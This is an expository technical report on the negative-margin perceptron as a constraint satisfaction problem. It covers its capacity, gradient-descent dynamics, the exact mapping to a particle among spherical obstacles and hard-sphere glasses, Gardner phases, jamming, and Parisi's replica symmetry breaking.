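# Training dynamics of the non-convex perceptron and the analogy with hard-sphere glasses

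## Background: perceptrons, constraints and glasses

A perceptron is the simplest artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the sum. Training a perceptron means finding weights that give the right answer on a list of examples. Each example rules out some choices of weights, so training is a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that meet many conditions at once. In the classical version the search is easy because the acceptable weights form a convex region, one without holes or dents. The non-convex perceptron relaxes the conditions, but this makes the search harder because each example now cuts a hole out of the space of weights.

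Franz and Parisi (2015), in *The simplest model of jamming*, proposed this variant as a simplified model of hard balls packed so tightly that they can no longer move. Statisticians became interested in it as a way to study how adding parameters makes neural networks easier to train. Practitioners often add parameters until gradient descent, the standard training method, fits all the data. Convex models cannot show this change from hard to easy because they are easy to train at any size. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, therefore studied the perceptron with a negative margin as the simplest non-convex learning problem they could think of.

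### The model and its loss

The weights form a vector x of N real numbers whose squares add up to N, so x lies on a sphere of radius √N. There are M = αN patterns, and the ratio α is the constraint density. A pattern ξ is an input vector multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so the perceptron classifies that input correctly when ξ·x is positive. The model asks for a little more than this, or a little less, depending on a number κ called the margin. For pattern number μ, the gap is

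$$h_\mu = \frac{\xi^\mu\cdot x}{\sqrt N}-\kappa ,$$

and the constraint is $h_\mu \ge 0$. A negative gap is a violation.

The components of every pattern are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of a pattern with a random weight vector x, divided by √N, is also a standard Gaussian, so the relevant margins are of order one. A random weight vector violates half of its constraints at κ = 0, about 84% at κ = 1, and about 16% at κ = −1.

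With a positive margin, the perceptron still classifies an input correctly after slight corruption. A negative margin lets the product fall on the wrong side of zero, by up to |κ|, so a perceptron can satisfy the constraints without classifying every pattern correctly. Montanari and colleagues describe a case where a statistician might want a negative margin. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes with margin κ₀, but measurement error shifts each input by up to r₀, which is larger than κ₀. The true boundary then guarantees only the margin κ₀ − r₀, which is negative. They add that no particular application motivates their interest.

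Training minimises the loss

$$H(x)=\frac12\sum_{\mu=1}^{M} h_\mu^2\,\theta(-h_\mu),$$

where θ equals 1 for positive arguments and 0 otherwise, so only violated constraints count. Machine learning calls this the squared hinge loss. It is zero exactly when x satisfies every constraint.

Notation varies between papers. Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2017) write the margin as σ in *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems*. Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues (2017) write it as w in *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model*, and absorb the factor 1/√N into the patterns. The loss printed by Franz and Parisi has a sign error and, taken literally, would penalise satisfied constraints. Throughout this report, a positive gap means a satisfied constraint, and the non-convex case is κ < 0.

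### Random labels and memory

In the standard version, each label is random, with both signs equally likely. A Gaussian vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so multiplying it by its label leaves its distribution unchanged, and the patterns are random directions. Because the labels are random, a perceptron that satisfies every constraint has learned nothing about the labels of new inputs. As Montanari and colleagues point out, no model can beat guessing on such data. The problem measures how many arbitrary associations N weights can store.

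The problem was originally about memory. In the 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns a network of two-state neurons could store as fixed points, which are states that the network's dynamics leave unchanged. Shcherbina and Tirozzi explain in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* that the positive margin was introduced to surround each stored pattern with a neighbourhood from which the network returns to it. In *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, Zecchina and Perrupato (2026) call the random-label problem the "storage" setting and contrast it with the "teacher–student" setting, where a hidden weight vector produces the labels and there is a rule to recover.

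Random labels are a poor model for studying generalisation, but a better one for studying optimisation. Montanari and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which image-recognition networks reached vanishing training error even after the experimenters replaced the true labels with random ones. This changed convergence quantitatively, but not obviously qualitatively. Whether a method can fit the data is thus partly a separate question from whether the fit is useful, and the random perceptron lets us study the first question on its own.

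### Existence of solutions and the search for them

For a given margin, adding patterns shrinks the set of acceptable weights until none remain. When N and M grow together at fixed α, the transition becomes sharp. The probability that a solution exists approaches one when α is below a critical density, the capacity $\alpha_c(\kappa)$, and zero when α is above it. Physicists and computer scientists call these the satisfiable (SAT) and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) phases.

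That a solution exists does not mean an algorithm can find it in reasonable time. Gradient descent starts from a random x, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, rescales x to length √N, and repeats. As the step size goes to zero the steps merge into a smooth path, called gradient flow:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{\mu:\,h_\mu<0}|h_\mu|\,\xi_i^\mu-\nu(t)\,x_i .$$

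Each violated pattern pulls the weights towards itself with a force proportional to the violation, while satisfied patterns exert no force. The last term keeps x on the sphere, with ν(t) chosen to ensure this. Agoritsas and colleagues treat a more general equation with added random noise (Langevin dynamics). Without the noise, only the patterns and the starting point are random.

The loss never rises along this path. The flow ends either at zero loss or at a point where some constraints are still violated but their pulls cancel out. The gradient-descent threshold is the density above which gradient descent from a random start no longer reaches zero loss. It cannot exceed the capacity. According to *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi, 2022), the two are equal for positive margins, but the threshold can be lower for negative margins.

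### Why the sign of the margin matters

A globe illustrates the difference between the two regimes. If a single pattern points to the north pole, its constraint allows only points north of a certain latitude. For positive κ, that latitude lies in the northern hemisphere and the allowed region is a polar cap; for κ = 0, it is the equator. In both cases, the shortest route between two allowed points stays inside the allowed region, which is what convexity means on a sphere.

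For negative κ the line lies south of the equator, and the constraint removes a cap smaller than a hemisphere around the south pole. The allowed region is then not convex. If the cap begins at 60° south, for example, two points at 55° south on opposite meridians are both allowed, but the shortest path between them runs over the pole and through the forbidden cap.

Each additional pattern removes another region in a random direction. If every allowed region is convex, their intersection is also convex, so the solutions form one connected piece. If the patterns instead cut holes in the space, Urbani (2018) notes in *Statistical Physics of glassy systems* that the remaining space may consist of disconnected regions.

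The globe picture exaggerates how far the edge of a cap lies from the equator. In N dimensions the distance is only about |κ|/√N radians, or roughly half a degree for κ = −1 and N = 10,000. *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (Kent-Dobias, 2025) accordingly describes the perceptron as always having nearly flat constraints. The sign of the slight remaining curvature still determines whether the problem is convex.

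Montanari and colleagues make the same distinction algebraically. For κ > 0, one can replace the sphere with the solid ball it encloses. Stretching a solution inside the ball to full length multiplies every product ξ·x by the same factor, which only increases a positive margin. The search is therefore over a convex body, for which efficient algorithms exist. For κ < 0, stretching makes negative products more negative and can break constraints. The problem becomes finding the longest vector in a polytope, a region with flat faces, which is a non-convex problem.

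"Non-convex" here describes the set of solutions. The shape of the loss is a separate matter. As a function of N unrestricted weights, the loss is convex at every margin, negative ones included, because each term squares the negative part of a linear function. Without the sphere a negative margin would even be trivial, since x = 0 satisfies everything. The trouble comes from holding the length fixed, and it appears in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of the loss in each direction. For movements along the sphere the Hessian is

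$$\mathcal H_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu:\,h_\mu<0}\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu+\nu\,\delta_{ij},\qquad \nu=-\frac1N\sum_{\mu:\,h_\mu<0}h_\mu(h_\mu+\kappa),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term can never make the curvature negative. The second can. If κ is negative, then $h_\mu$ and $h_\mu+\kappa$ are both negative for a violated constraint, their product is positive, and ν is below zero. Every violation then bends the loss downwards in all directions at once. If κ is positive, small violations do the opposite.

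Gradient descent can succeed even when the solution set is non-convex. With a negative margin and only a few patterns, the allowed region is nearly the whole sphere, and gradient descent leaves any excluded region it starts in. A convex solution set also doesn't guarantee success for every loss, because a function of one variable can be zero on a single interval and still have a positive local minimum elsewhere where descent gets stuck.

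For κ ≥ 0, if y is a solution and x lies less than a quarter turn away from it, rotating x slightly towards y reduces every violation at x, so x cannot be a trap in the perceptron loss. This argument fails for κ < 0, because moving from a point just short of the middle of a hole towards a solution on the far side first makes the violation deeper.

### The capacity for margins of zero or more

Gardner and Bernard Derrida found an exact formula for the capacity in the convex regime, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. Their calculation uses the overlap q = x·y/N of two weight vectors x and y, which is 1 when the vectors coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Because the solutions form a single convex region, almost all pairs of them have the same overlap. Adding patterns shrinks the region and pushes q towards 1, and the capacity is the density of patterns at which q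 reaches 1.

To find q one needs the typical volume of the set of solutions, averaged over patterns. The replica method obtains it by considering several copies of the weights that all face the same patterns. Franz and colleagues give the resulting condition on q as

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)^2}=\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dh}{\sqrt{2\pi q}}\;e^{-(h+\kappa)^2/2q}\left[\frac{d}{dh}\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)\right]^2 ,$$

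with Φ the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Now let q approach 1. For positive h the function Φ tends to 1, its logarithm is flat, and the bracket contributes nothing. For negative h the logarithm behaves like −h²/2(1−q), so the squared bracket tends to h²/(1−q)². The factors of (1−q)² cancel on the two sides and leave

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c(\kappa)}=\int_{-\infty}^{0}\frac{dh}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;h^2\,e^{-(h+\kappa)^2/2}.$$

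At κ = 0 the integral is half the variance of a standard Gaussian, or ½, and the capacity is 2. For other margins it works out as (1+κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ), where φ is the Gaussian density. At κ = 1 that is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242 ≈ 1.92, which gives a capacity of about 0.52. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can therefore store about 2,000 random patterns if it only has to get the signs right, but only about 520 with a margin of one. (Franz and Parisi write the integral in an equivalent form over (h+κ)², but print a minus sign in place of the plus. Their printed version would give 1.05 at κ = 1.)

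The integral has a plain meaning. It is the average squared violation of one constraint by a random, untrained weight vector. The squared violations of such a vector over all M patterns thus add up to about Nα/α_c, and the capacity is the density at which this sum reaches N. Above capacity, Franz and colleagues find that the smallest achievable loss per weight is

$$\frac{H_{\min}}{N}=\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_c}}-1\right)^2 .$$

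The constraint violations form a vector whose length before training is √N·√(α/α_c). The best possible training shortens this vector by exactly √N, so the problem is satisfiable if the initial length is at most √N.

The replica method is not rigorous, but Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved its capacity formula for κ ≥ 0 and patterns with components ±1. Their proof relies mainly on convexity. It uses the Brunn–Minkowski theorem on slices of convex bodies to show that correlations between different weights vanish as N grows. This argument cannot be used at negative margins, where Franz and Parisi expect the formula to give only an upper bound on the capacity. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) described zero margin as a rather simple case in which good algorithms can attain the capacity.

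### Glasses, hard spheres and soft spheres

A glass is a solid without crystalline order. Urbani remarks that a snapshot of its particles is practically indistinguishable from a snapshot of the liquid. Unlike the liquid, however, the glass resists deformation. Glasses are usually made by cooling a liquid too fast for it to crystallise. As the temperature falls, the particles take longer to rearrange, and this relaxation time can grow by many orders of magnitude.

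A system is in equilibrium when it visits each possible configuration with a frequency proportional to exp(−energy/temperature) and no longer depends on its initial state. Reaching equilibrium takes at least the relaxation time. Once the relaxation time exceeds the time available, the system falls out of equilibrium. It freezes into one of a great many disordered arrangements, and its properties depend on its history. Slower cooling typically gives a glass of lower energy, as Folena and colleagues note.

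Hard spheres are the simplest particles that form a glass. They cannot overlap and do not otherwise interact. All allowed arrangements have the same energy, so temperature only sets how fast the spheres move, and the important variable is density, the fraction of space they fill. At low density, a sphere flies freely between collisions and eventually diffuses away. At high density, its neighbours form a cage, and it rattles inside for a long time before escaping. The escape time grows steeply with compression. At some density it exceeds the length of any simulation, and the fluid has become a glass. In Urbani's account, this density depends on the rate of compression, because slower compression lets the spheres keep rearranging up to higher densities.

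Soft spheres can overlap, but overlapping raises their energy. In the usual model, two spheres of diameter D whose centres are a distance r < D apart have an interaction energy of ½(r − D)², and spheres that do not overlap have none. Franz and colleagues chose the perceptron's loss to have the same form, with the gap $h_\mu$ in place of r − D. An arrangement of soft spheres with zero energy is a valid arrangement of hard spheres, just as weights with zero loss satisfy every constraint. The UNSAT phase has a counterpart only in soft spheres, because hard spheres cannot overlap.

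Identical spheres can crystallise, and the crystal is usually denser than any disordered packing, so a theory of glasses has to exclude it explicitly. The perceptron is more convenient in this respect because its patterns are random and stay fixed during training, which rules out a crystal.

If the loss is an energy, equilibrium at zero temperature in the SAT phase means sampling uniformly from all solutions. The capacity formula is an equilibrium result of this kind, since it concerns the volume of the solution set and involves no training. Gradient descent is the opposite extreme. A random starting point corresponds to infinite temperature, and Folena and colleagues describe noiseless descent from there as very fast cooling, which is how a liquid becomes a glass.

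## The perceptron as a particle among spherical obstacles

The perceptron's loss has the same form as the energy of soft spheres because each constraint on the weights also sets a minimum distance from a fixed point. Franz and Parisi built their model on this fact by replacing the interactions between spheres with a random background, in which one particle moves on a sphere of radius √N and must keep a minimum distance from M obstacles on the same sphere.

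To see that this is the perceptron, take a pattern ξ of length √N and compute the squared distance between the weights x and the opposite point −ξ:

$$|x+\xi|^2=|x|^2+|\xi|^2+2\,\xi\cdot x=2N+2\sqrt N\,(h+\kappa).$$

The gap h is positive exactly when this squared distance exceeds σ² = 2N + 2√N κ. Each pattern therefore acts as a ball of radius σ centred at −ξ, and x satisfies the constraint when it lies outside the ball. Franz and Parisi centre the ball at ξ instead, which makes no statistical difference because ξ and −ξ are equally likely. They also give every pattern length √N. A Gaussian pattern's length differs slightly from √N, but rescaling the pattern multiplies its margin by a factor that tends to 1 as N grows.

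For N = 100 and κ = −0.5, σ² = 200 − 10 = 190, so the weights, which lie on a sphere of radius 10, must stay at least 13.8 away from the centre of each obstacle. Perpendicular vectors on this sphere are 14.1 apart, so each obstacle reaches almost to its equator, covering a cap with an angular radius of arccos(0.05), or about 87 degrees. On an ordinary globe, such a cap would cover 47.5% of the surface. In high dimensions it covers less, because nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. The large-N limit of the covered fraction is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. With 300 of these obstacles, a random weight vector lies inside roughly 93 of them.

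Raising the margin enlarges the obstacles. In simulations with α = 3, Franz and Parisi began with obstacles too large to avoid and shrank them until the overlaps vanished, at κ ≈ −0.43. The 300 obstacles in the example are slightly smaller than the obstacles at that point, so they usually leave some room for the particle even though each covers almost a third of the sphere.

The energies also match, up to a factor of two that only changes the unit of energy. If r is the distance from x to the centre of an obstacle, then r² − σ² = 2√N h, so r − σ ≈ h/√2 for large N. A violated constraint contributes ½h² ≈ (r − σ)² to the loss, which is twice the usual soft-sphere energy.

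### A dictionary

| Perceptron | Spheres |
|---|---|
| Weight vector x | Position of the particle, or of all the particles together |
| Pattern ξ | Obstacle, or a pair of particles that must not overlap |
| Gap h | Distance between two surfaces, negative for an overlap |
| Loss | Total overlap energy |
| Constraint density α and margin κ | Number and size of the obstacles, hence packing density |
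| Weights with zero loss | Valid arrangement of hard spheres |
| Capacity | Highest density at which a disordered arrangement without overlaps exists |
| Gradient flow from random weights | Very fast cooling from infinite temperature |
| Gradient-descent threshold | Density above which fast cooling leaves overlaps behind |

The perceptron can become more crowded in two ways. Machine learning researchers usually fix the margin κ and add patterns, which increases the number of obstacles. Physicists who study packings more often let a fixed number of spheres grow, which corresponds to raising κ at fixed α. Franz and Parisi therefore treat the search for the largest possible margin as the analogue of the search for the densest packing.

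Jamming has two entries in the dictionary because the density at which particles jam depends on how one packs them. Galliano and Berthier (2026), in *Glass and jamming transitions in a random organization model*, simulated disks of two sizes in a plane. At each step, they pushed every overlapping pair apart by a small random amount, and they gradually reduced the size of the pushes. When they started from disks first equilibrated at a higher pressure, the motion stopped at a higher density, and the jamming density changed too. They conclude that jamming densities form a continuous line rather than a single value. The capacity of a perceptron, by contrast, depends only on the margin. A jamming density from a simulation therefore corresponds to the threshold of a particular algorithm, and one has to name that algorithm.

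### From liquid to jammed packing

Theorists can solve hard spheres in the limit where the number of spatial dimensions d goes to infinity, provided they leave crystals aside. The convenient measure of density is then

$$\hat\varphi=\frac{2^d\varphi}{d},$$

where φ is the fraction of space that the spheres fill. To picture this number, drop the spheres at random, allow overlaps, count how many others overlap a given sphere on average, and divide by d. The corresponding number for the perceptron is αΦ(κ), the number of constraints per weight that a random weight vector violates. It is about 0.93 in the example above.

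At low density the spheres form a liquid. The liquid becomes a glass at $\hat\varphi$ ≈ 4.81, where neighboring spheres trap each sphere in a cage and its long-run displacement drops abruptly from infinity to a small finite value.

Squeezing the glass further shrinks the cages. At first, each sphere still explores its whole cage. Franz and Parisi explain that at a higher pressure the cages split into smaller cages, and keep splitting as the pressure rises. This regime is called the Gardner phase, after Elizabeth Gardner, who also found a similar transition in a model of disordered magnets. Compression ends at jamming, where the pressure is infinite and the cages have shrunk to nothing.

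Cage splitting is a collective effect. In the simple glass, the spheres can move together through one connected set of arrangements. In the Gardner phase, barriers divide this set into basins, the basins into sub-basins, and so on. The perceptron has only one particle, so its cage is the set of allowed weights the particle can reach, and a split divides this set.

A hierarchy of this sort has a geometric signature, called ultrametricity. For any three states a, b and c, the distances obey

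$$d(a,c)\le \max\left[d(a,b),\,d(b,c)\right],$$

which is stricter than the ordinary triangle inequality and forces the two longest sides of every triangle to be equal. Family trees have this property. Two sisters are equally distant from a cousin, if distance means the number of generations back to a common ancestor.

These phases describe hard spheres that have time to explore the available arrangements. Gradient descent has no thermal motion, so the boundary between liquid and glass need not apply to it. Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), in *Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite dimensions*, estimate that gradient descent jams spheres at $\hat\varphi$ ≈ 4.2, a density at which hard spheres in thermal motion would still be liquid.

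### Evidence for the hierarchy

The infinite-dimensional solution does not guarantee that real packings have a Gardner phase. To look for one in three dimensions, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and ultrametric barriers in the energy landscape of jammed granular matter*, simulated frictionless soft spheres compressed slightly beyond jamming. They mapped the energy minima and the saddles, where all forces balance but the energy decreases in at least one direction. From a random minimum, their algorithm climbed to a saddle with four downhill directions, then descended along many routes, recording the minima and lower saddles it found.

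They measured the distance between two minima by comparing which spheres touch and in which directions. They then constructed the closest ultrametric set of distances below the measured ones. The relative difference between the two sets shrank towards zero for larger systems closer to jamming. This agrees with the infinite-dimensional theory and with an earlier simulation that found minima by repeatedly shaking the packing.

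Wu and colleagues define the barrier height between two minima as the highest point on the route whose peak is lowest. Barrier heights defined this way always obey the ultrametric inequality, so only their distribution gives information about the landscape. The heights had no typical scale, and their frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to the height, as one expects from a hierarchy with many levels. However, these statistics come from packings of only 64 spheres, and the minima in each map all lie below the same saddle. The result supports the hierarchy near jamming in small systems but leaves open how it develops in large ones.

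Galliano and Berthier also report a complex landscape reminiscent of a Gardner phase in their two-dimensional disks near jamming. The disks do not move by descending an energy, so this behaviour does not seem to depend on one kind of dynamics.

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 qualify the picture in infinite dimensions. *Contact-number hyperuniformity at glass close packing in infinite dimensions* (Ikeda, 2026) studies the packing that results from compressing the densest possible glass. Near this packing, the range of densities with a Gardner hierarchy narrows in proportion to 1/log d. In the infinite-dimensional limit, a system can therefore approach jamming from the compressed side without entering a Gardner phase, and only the jamming point itself is marginal. The scaled density $\hat\varphi$ of this packing grows like log d. The hierarchy can survive in packings that jam at a finite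 $\hat\varphi$, such as those that gradient descent produces. In the perceptron, Franz and Parisi expect a hierarchical phase just before jamming at every negative margin.

Ikeda and Zamponi (2026), in *High-dimensional theory of the glass transition revisited*, question an earlier step in the sequence, the change from liquid to glass. The standard calculation compares several copies of the same glass and assumes that every particle stays near the same place in all of them. Ikeda and Zamponi let some particles have different positions in different copies, as they would after hopping. The simple glass is then unstable until $\hat\varphi$ reaches about ½ log d, which is far above 4.81 once d is large enough. The ideal glass density, at which the liquid runs out of distinct glassy states, stays at log d to leading order.

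Spheres that diffuse without appearing or disappearing still stop moving at a density of 4.81. Ikeda and Zamponi conjecture that the higher density applies to dynamics that insert and remove particles. Since ½ log d exceeds 4.81 only when d is above about 15,000, the result is far from any real packing. The main lesson for the perceptron is that the density at which motion stops depends on which moves the dynamics allows. Gradient flow neither adds nor removes weights, so the conventional theory is the closer comparison.

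### Many moving spheres and one moving particle

The mapping onto obstacles is exact, but the perceptron's obstacles are random and never move. In a glass, each sphere is an obstacle to the others, and their own motion produces the disorder. If one sphere pushes its neighbour, the neighbour moves and pushes others in turn.

An older model, the random Lorentz gas, helps to settle whether this matters. In it, a single tracer moves among fixed spherical obstacles at independent random positions, and the obstacles may overlap. Hendrik Lorentz introduced the original version in 1905 to describe electrons moving through a metal. Like the perceptron, the Lorentz gas has one moving particle and fixed disorder, but its space is flat and its only parameter is the scaled density $\hat\varphi$, which is the average number of obstacles that cover a random point, divided by d.

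*Interplay between percolation and glassiness in the random Lorentz gas* (Biroli, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2020) solved this model in infinite dimensions. The tracer becomes caged at $\hat\varphi$ ≈ 2.40, exactly half the density at which hard spheres become caged. *Mean-field caging in a random Lorentz gas* (Biroli, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) extended the result from the size of the cages to the tracer's motion. With thermal noise, the tracer and a sphere in an equilibrium liquid obey the same equations after rescaling by a factor of two. Manacorda and Zamponi use the same correspondence for gradient descent from random positions.

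A Lorentz gas at density $\hat\varphi$ corresponds to many spheres at density $2\hat\varphi$, with the tracer's friction coefficient set to half that of a sphere. The tracer's mean squared displacement is then twice that of a sphere, and the two systems have the same energy and number of contacts per degree of freedom.

The factor of two in the displacement arises because only the tracer moves in the Lorentz gas, so its displacement accounts for the whole change in its separation from an obstacle. When two spheres move independently, each contributes half of the mean squared change in their separation. The number of contacts required for isostaticity also differs by a factor of two. A tracer with d coordinates needs d contacts, whereas a sphere in a packing needs 2d on average, because two spheres share each contact.

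This simple conversion works because the dimension is high. A particle interacts with about d others at a time, and almost all of them lie in directions nearly perpendicular to one another. A push from one neighbour therefore hardly changes the distance to another. Biroli and colleagues treat the forces from different obstacles as uncorrelated in their calculation, so the total force acts as random noise together with a friction that depends on the tracer's past motion. In this limit, whether the neighbours are fixed or moving affects only the factors of two.

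The equivalence removes two objections to the analogy, but only in infinite dimensions. The objections are that the perceptron has only one particle and that its disorder is fixed. Real glasses are also affected by cooperative processes involving many particles, such as crystal growth or the spread of motion from one mobile region to the next, which the Lorentz gas leaves out by construction.

### Leaking cages in few dimensions

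The Lorentz gas also shows how the infinite-dimensional theory fails in two or three dimensions. There, the tracer stops diffusing at the void percolation threshold, the density at which the empty space between the obstacles breaks up into separate pockets. As the density rises towards this threshold, the pockets close off gradually, and the typical distance that a trapped tracer can travel changes continuously. The infinite-dimensional theory instead predicts a sudden jump to a small cage.

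Biroli and colleagues computed the percolation threshold in two to nine dimensions. Up to eight dimensions, it lies below the caging density of 2.40, so the tracer is already trapped before the theoretical glass transition. In nine dimensions, the threshold is about 2.46, slightly above the caging density, and the trend suggests a value of about 3.42 in infinite dimensions. At densities between 2.40 and the threshold, the tracer sits in cages with narrow openings. It eventually escapes, but the escape time grows exponentially with the dimension.

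For some years it was unclear whether this intermediate range would keep widening as d increases, since the numerical results were also consistent with a threshold that grows like log d. Charbonneau and Michelen (2026), in *On the critical value of void percolation in high dimensions*, proved that the threshold lies between $\hat\varphi$ = ½ and $\hat\varphi$ = 5 in all sufficiently high dimensions. The range in which cages leak therefore has a bounded width in these units, although the proof does not determine that width or show that the threshold has a limit.

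In low dimensions, the leaks turn the sharp glass transition into a gradual slowdown. The infinite-dimensional theory is more accurate deep inside the glass, where its error in cage size is proportional to 1/d. *High-dimensional percolation criticality and hints of mean-field-like caging* (Charbonneau, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) also shows that a simple modification of the Lorentz gas makes both percolation and glass-like caging visible in three dimensions.

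This difficulty affects the comparison with real glasses more than the theory of the perceptron. The dimension of the perceptron's space is the number of weights, which is usually large, so the high-dimensional limit is natural here, although it is artificial for spheres. Gradient flow also has no thermal noise, so the particle only moves downhill, and no rare fluctuation can carry it through an opening.

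### How far the correspondence is exact

The perceptron is exactly a Lorentz gas on the surface of a sphere, for any number of weights and any margin. In infinite dimensions, the Lorentz gas in flat space is exactly equivalent to a system of many spheres. These two results do not imply that the perceptron is equivalent to such a system, because the surface of the sphere is curved.

Before training, the gaps of a perceptron follow a Gaussian distribution centred at |κ|. When the margin κ is strongly negative, this distribution grows like exp(|κ|h) for gaps h close to zero. The number of obstacles around a tracer in many dimensions also grows exponentially with the gap, so one might expect the perceptron to turn into the flat Lorentz gas as κ → −∞.

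In their later paper, Biroli and colleagues show that it does not. To obtain flat space, the radius of the sphere must go to infinity before the dimension does. The theory of the perceptron takes both limits together, with the squared radius proportional to the dimension. The term that holds the particle on the sphere disappears in the first case but remains in the second, even as κ → −∞. Hence one cannot convert a density of spheres into a constraint density. For example, the caging density of 2.40 gives no value of α at which a perceptron's solutions change character.

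The perceptron and hard spheres behave similarly close to jamming. For negative margins, Franz and Parisi found the same critical exponents in the perceptron as in high-dimensional hard spheres, although the gaps and forces have different distributions away from the critical region. This agreement requires non-convexity. The obstacle mapping alone cannot explain it, because the mapping holds equally well for positive margins, where the problem is convex and jamming is not critical.

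The perceptron resembles hard spheres less closely in the order of its phases. Franz and Parisi find the hard-sphere sequence, an abrupt transition to a simple glass and then a Gardner transition, only when the margin κ is below about −2.05. At negative margins closer to zero, the perceptron passes directly from the liquid phase to a hierarchical one.

Bautista and Corwin (2026), in *Slow Dynamics and the Geometry of Jammed Packings*, followed steepest descent from random starting points in packings of up to 128 spheres in two to five dimensions. They compared it with descent in the p-spin model, a standard infinite-dimensional model of disordered magnets. In both systems, the path ran past saddles with fewer and fewer downhill directions. The same type of curve described this decline in both, but its shape was markedly different in the packings, and raising the packings' dimension from two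 to five hardly narrowed the difference. The distribution of curvatures also changed shape during descent in the packings, whereas in the p-spin model it only shifted.

Bautista and Corwin could not find the cause of the discrepancy, which persisted when they smoothed the energy function and when they randomised which particles count as neighbours. Their comparison does not involve the perceptron, but it shows that two glassy systems can descend in a similar way and still slow down at different rates. The training time of a perceptron therefore has to be derived from the perceptron's own equations.

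## How the set of solutions breaks up before it vanishes

The perceptron's equations are easiest to solve when they leave training out and describe only the weights that satisfy every constraint. Elizabeth Gardner's approach was to compute how much of the sphere these weights fill. For a given set of patterns, the Gardner volume is

$$V=\int dx\,\prod_{\mu=1}^{M}\theta(h_\mu(x)),$$

where x runs over the sphere and the product is 1 if x satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. If we measure V as a fraction of the whole sphere, it starts at 1 and shrinks exponentially with N as patterns are added, so it is convenient to work with the entropy S = (log V)/N. At the capacity the last solutions shrink to a point and S falls to minus infinity.

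We take the logarithm of V before averaging over the patterns because a few sets of patterns with unusually large volumes would otherwise dominate the average. For large N, the entropy is nearly the same for all typical sets of patterns. The average of V itself is easy to compute but misleading. A random weight vector satisfies each constraint with probability Φ(−κ), so the average is Φ(−κ) to the power M, or about 10⁻⁴⁸ at κ = −0.5 with 300 patterns. This formula stays positive however many patterns there are, even beyond capacity, where almost every set of patterns has no solution.

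### Copies of the weights

The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly. The replica method gets around this with the identity

$$\log V=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{V^n-1}{n}.$$

When n is a whole number, Vⁿ is the volume available to n weight vectors that must all satisfy the same patterns. Physicists call these copies replicas. If we hold the copies fixed and draw a random pattern, its products with the copies (divided by √N) are n Gaussian numbers, and their covariances are the overlaps

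$$Q_{ab}=\frac{x^a\cdot x^b}{N}.$$

The average over patterns therefore depends on the copies only through the overlap matrix Q. Up to factors that do not matter for large N,

$$\overline{V^n}\simeq\int dQ\,\exp\left\{N\left[\tfrac12\log\det Q+\alpha\log P_Q\right]\right\},$$

where P_Q is the probability that n Gaussian numbers with covariance matrix Q all exceed κ. The first term measures how much room there is for copies with these overlaps, and it is largest when the copies are perpendicular. The second favours copies that lie close together, because a constraint that holds for one copy probably holds for its neighbours too. For large N, a single matrix that balances the two terms dominates the integral.

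The last step is to treat n as a continuous variable and send it to zero, which has no rigorous justification in general. Winer and Herderschee (2025), in *A Jammed Parisi Ansatz*, note that the correct matrix maximises the expression in square brackets when n is at least 1 but minimises it when n is below 1. So if we search too narrow a family of matrices, we should expect to overestimate the entropy and therefore the capacity.

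The narrowest sensible family gives every pair of copies the same overlap q. This is the replica-symmetric guess, and it seems natural because nothing distinguishes one copy from another. The entropy is then the minimum over q of

$$S(q)=\frac12\left[\log(1-q)+\frac{q}{1-q}\right]+\alpha\int\frac{dh}{\sqrt{2\pi q}}\,e^{-(h+\kappa)^2/2q}\,\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition on q that underlies the capacity formula for κ ≥ 0. A single overlap q is enough in that case because the solutions form one convex region. But if the solutions fall into groups, two solutions from the same group are more alike than two from different groups, and a single q cannot describe both kinds of pair.

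### Parisi's hierarchy

Giorgio Parisi described such groups with an overlap matrix. He divided the n copies into blocks of m. Copies in the same block have overlap q₁, and copies in different blocks have a smaller overlap q₀. Each copy shares its block with a fraction (m − 1)/(n − 1) of the others, which becomes 1 − m as n goes to zero. So m, originally the block size, becomes the probability that two random solutions belong to different groups, and lies between 0 and 1.

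Suppose q₀ = 0.4, q₁ = 0.8 and m = 0.3. Then 30% of pairs of solutions have overlap 0.4 and the other 70% have overlap 0.8. The squared distance between two weight vectors with overlap q is 2N(1 − q), so solutions in different groups are √3 times as far apart as solutions in the same group.

This is one-step replica symmetry breaking. Parisi's scheme repeats the step, with blocks inside blocks, to describe groups that consist of smaller groups. This structure appears in the function x(q), which is the probability that two random solutions have an overlap smaller than q. In the replica-symmetric case, x(q) jumps from 0 to 1 at a single overlap. One-step breaking gives two jumps, with a plateau at height m between them, and every further step adds another plateau.

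In full replica symmetry breaking, x(q) has infinitely many steps, which merge into a smooth rise from a smallest overlap $q_m$ to a largest overlap $q_M$, where it jumps to 1. Any overlap in this range can occur, so the groups have no typical separation. Each group divides into smaller groups, down to the smallest, whose members have overlap $q_M$ with one another. This nesting makes the distances between solutions ultrametric, like those between energy minima in packings near jamming.

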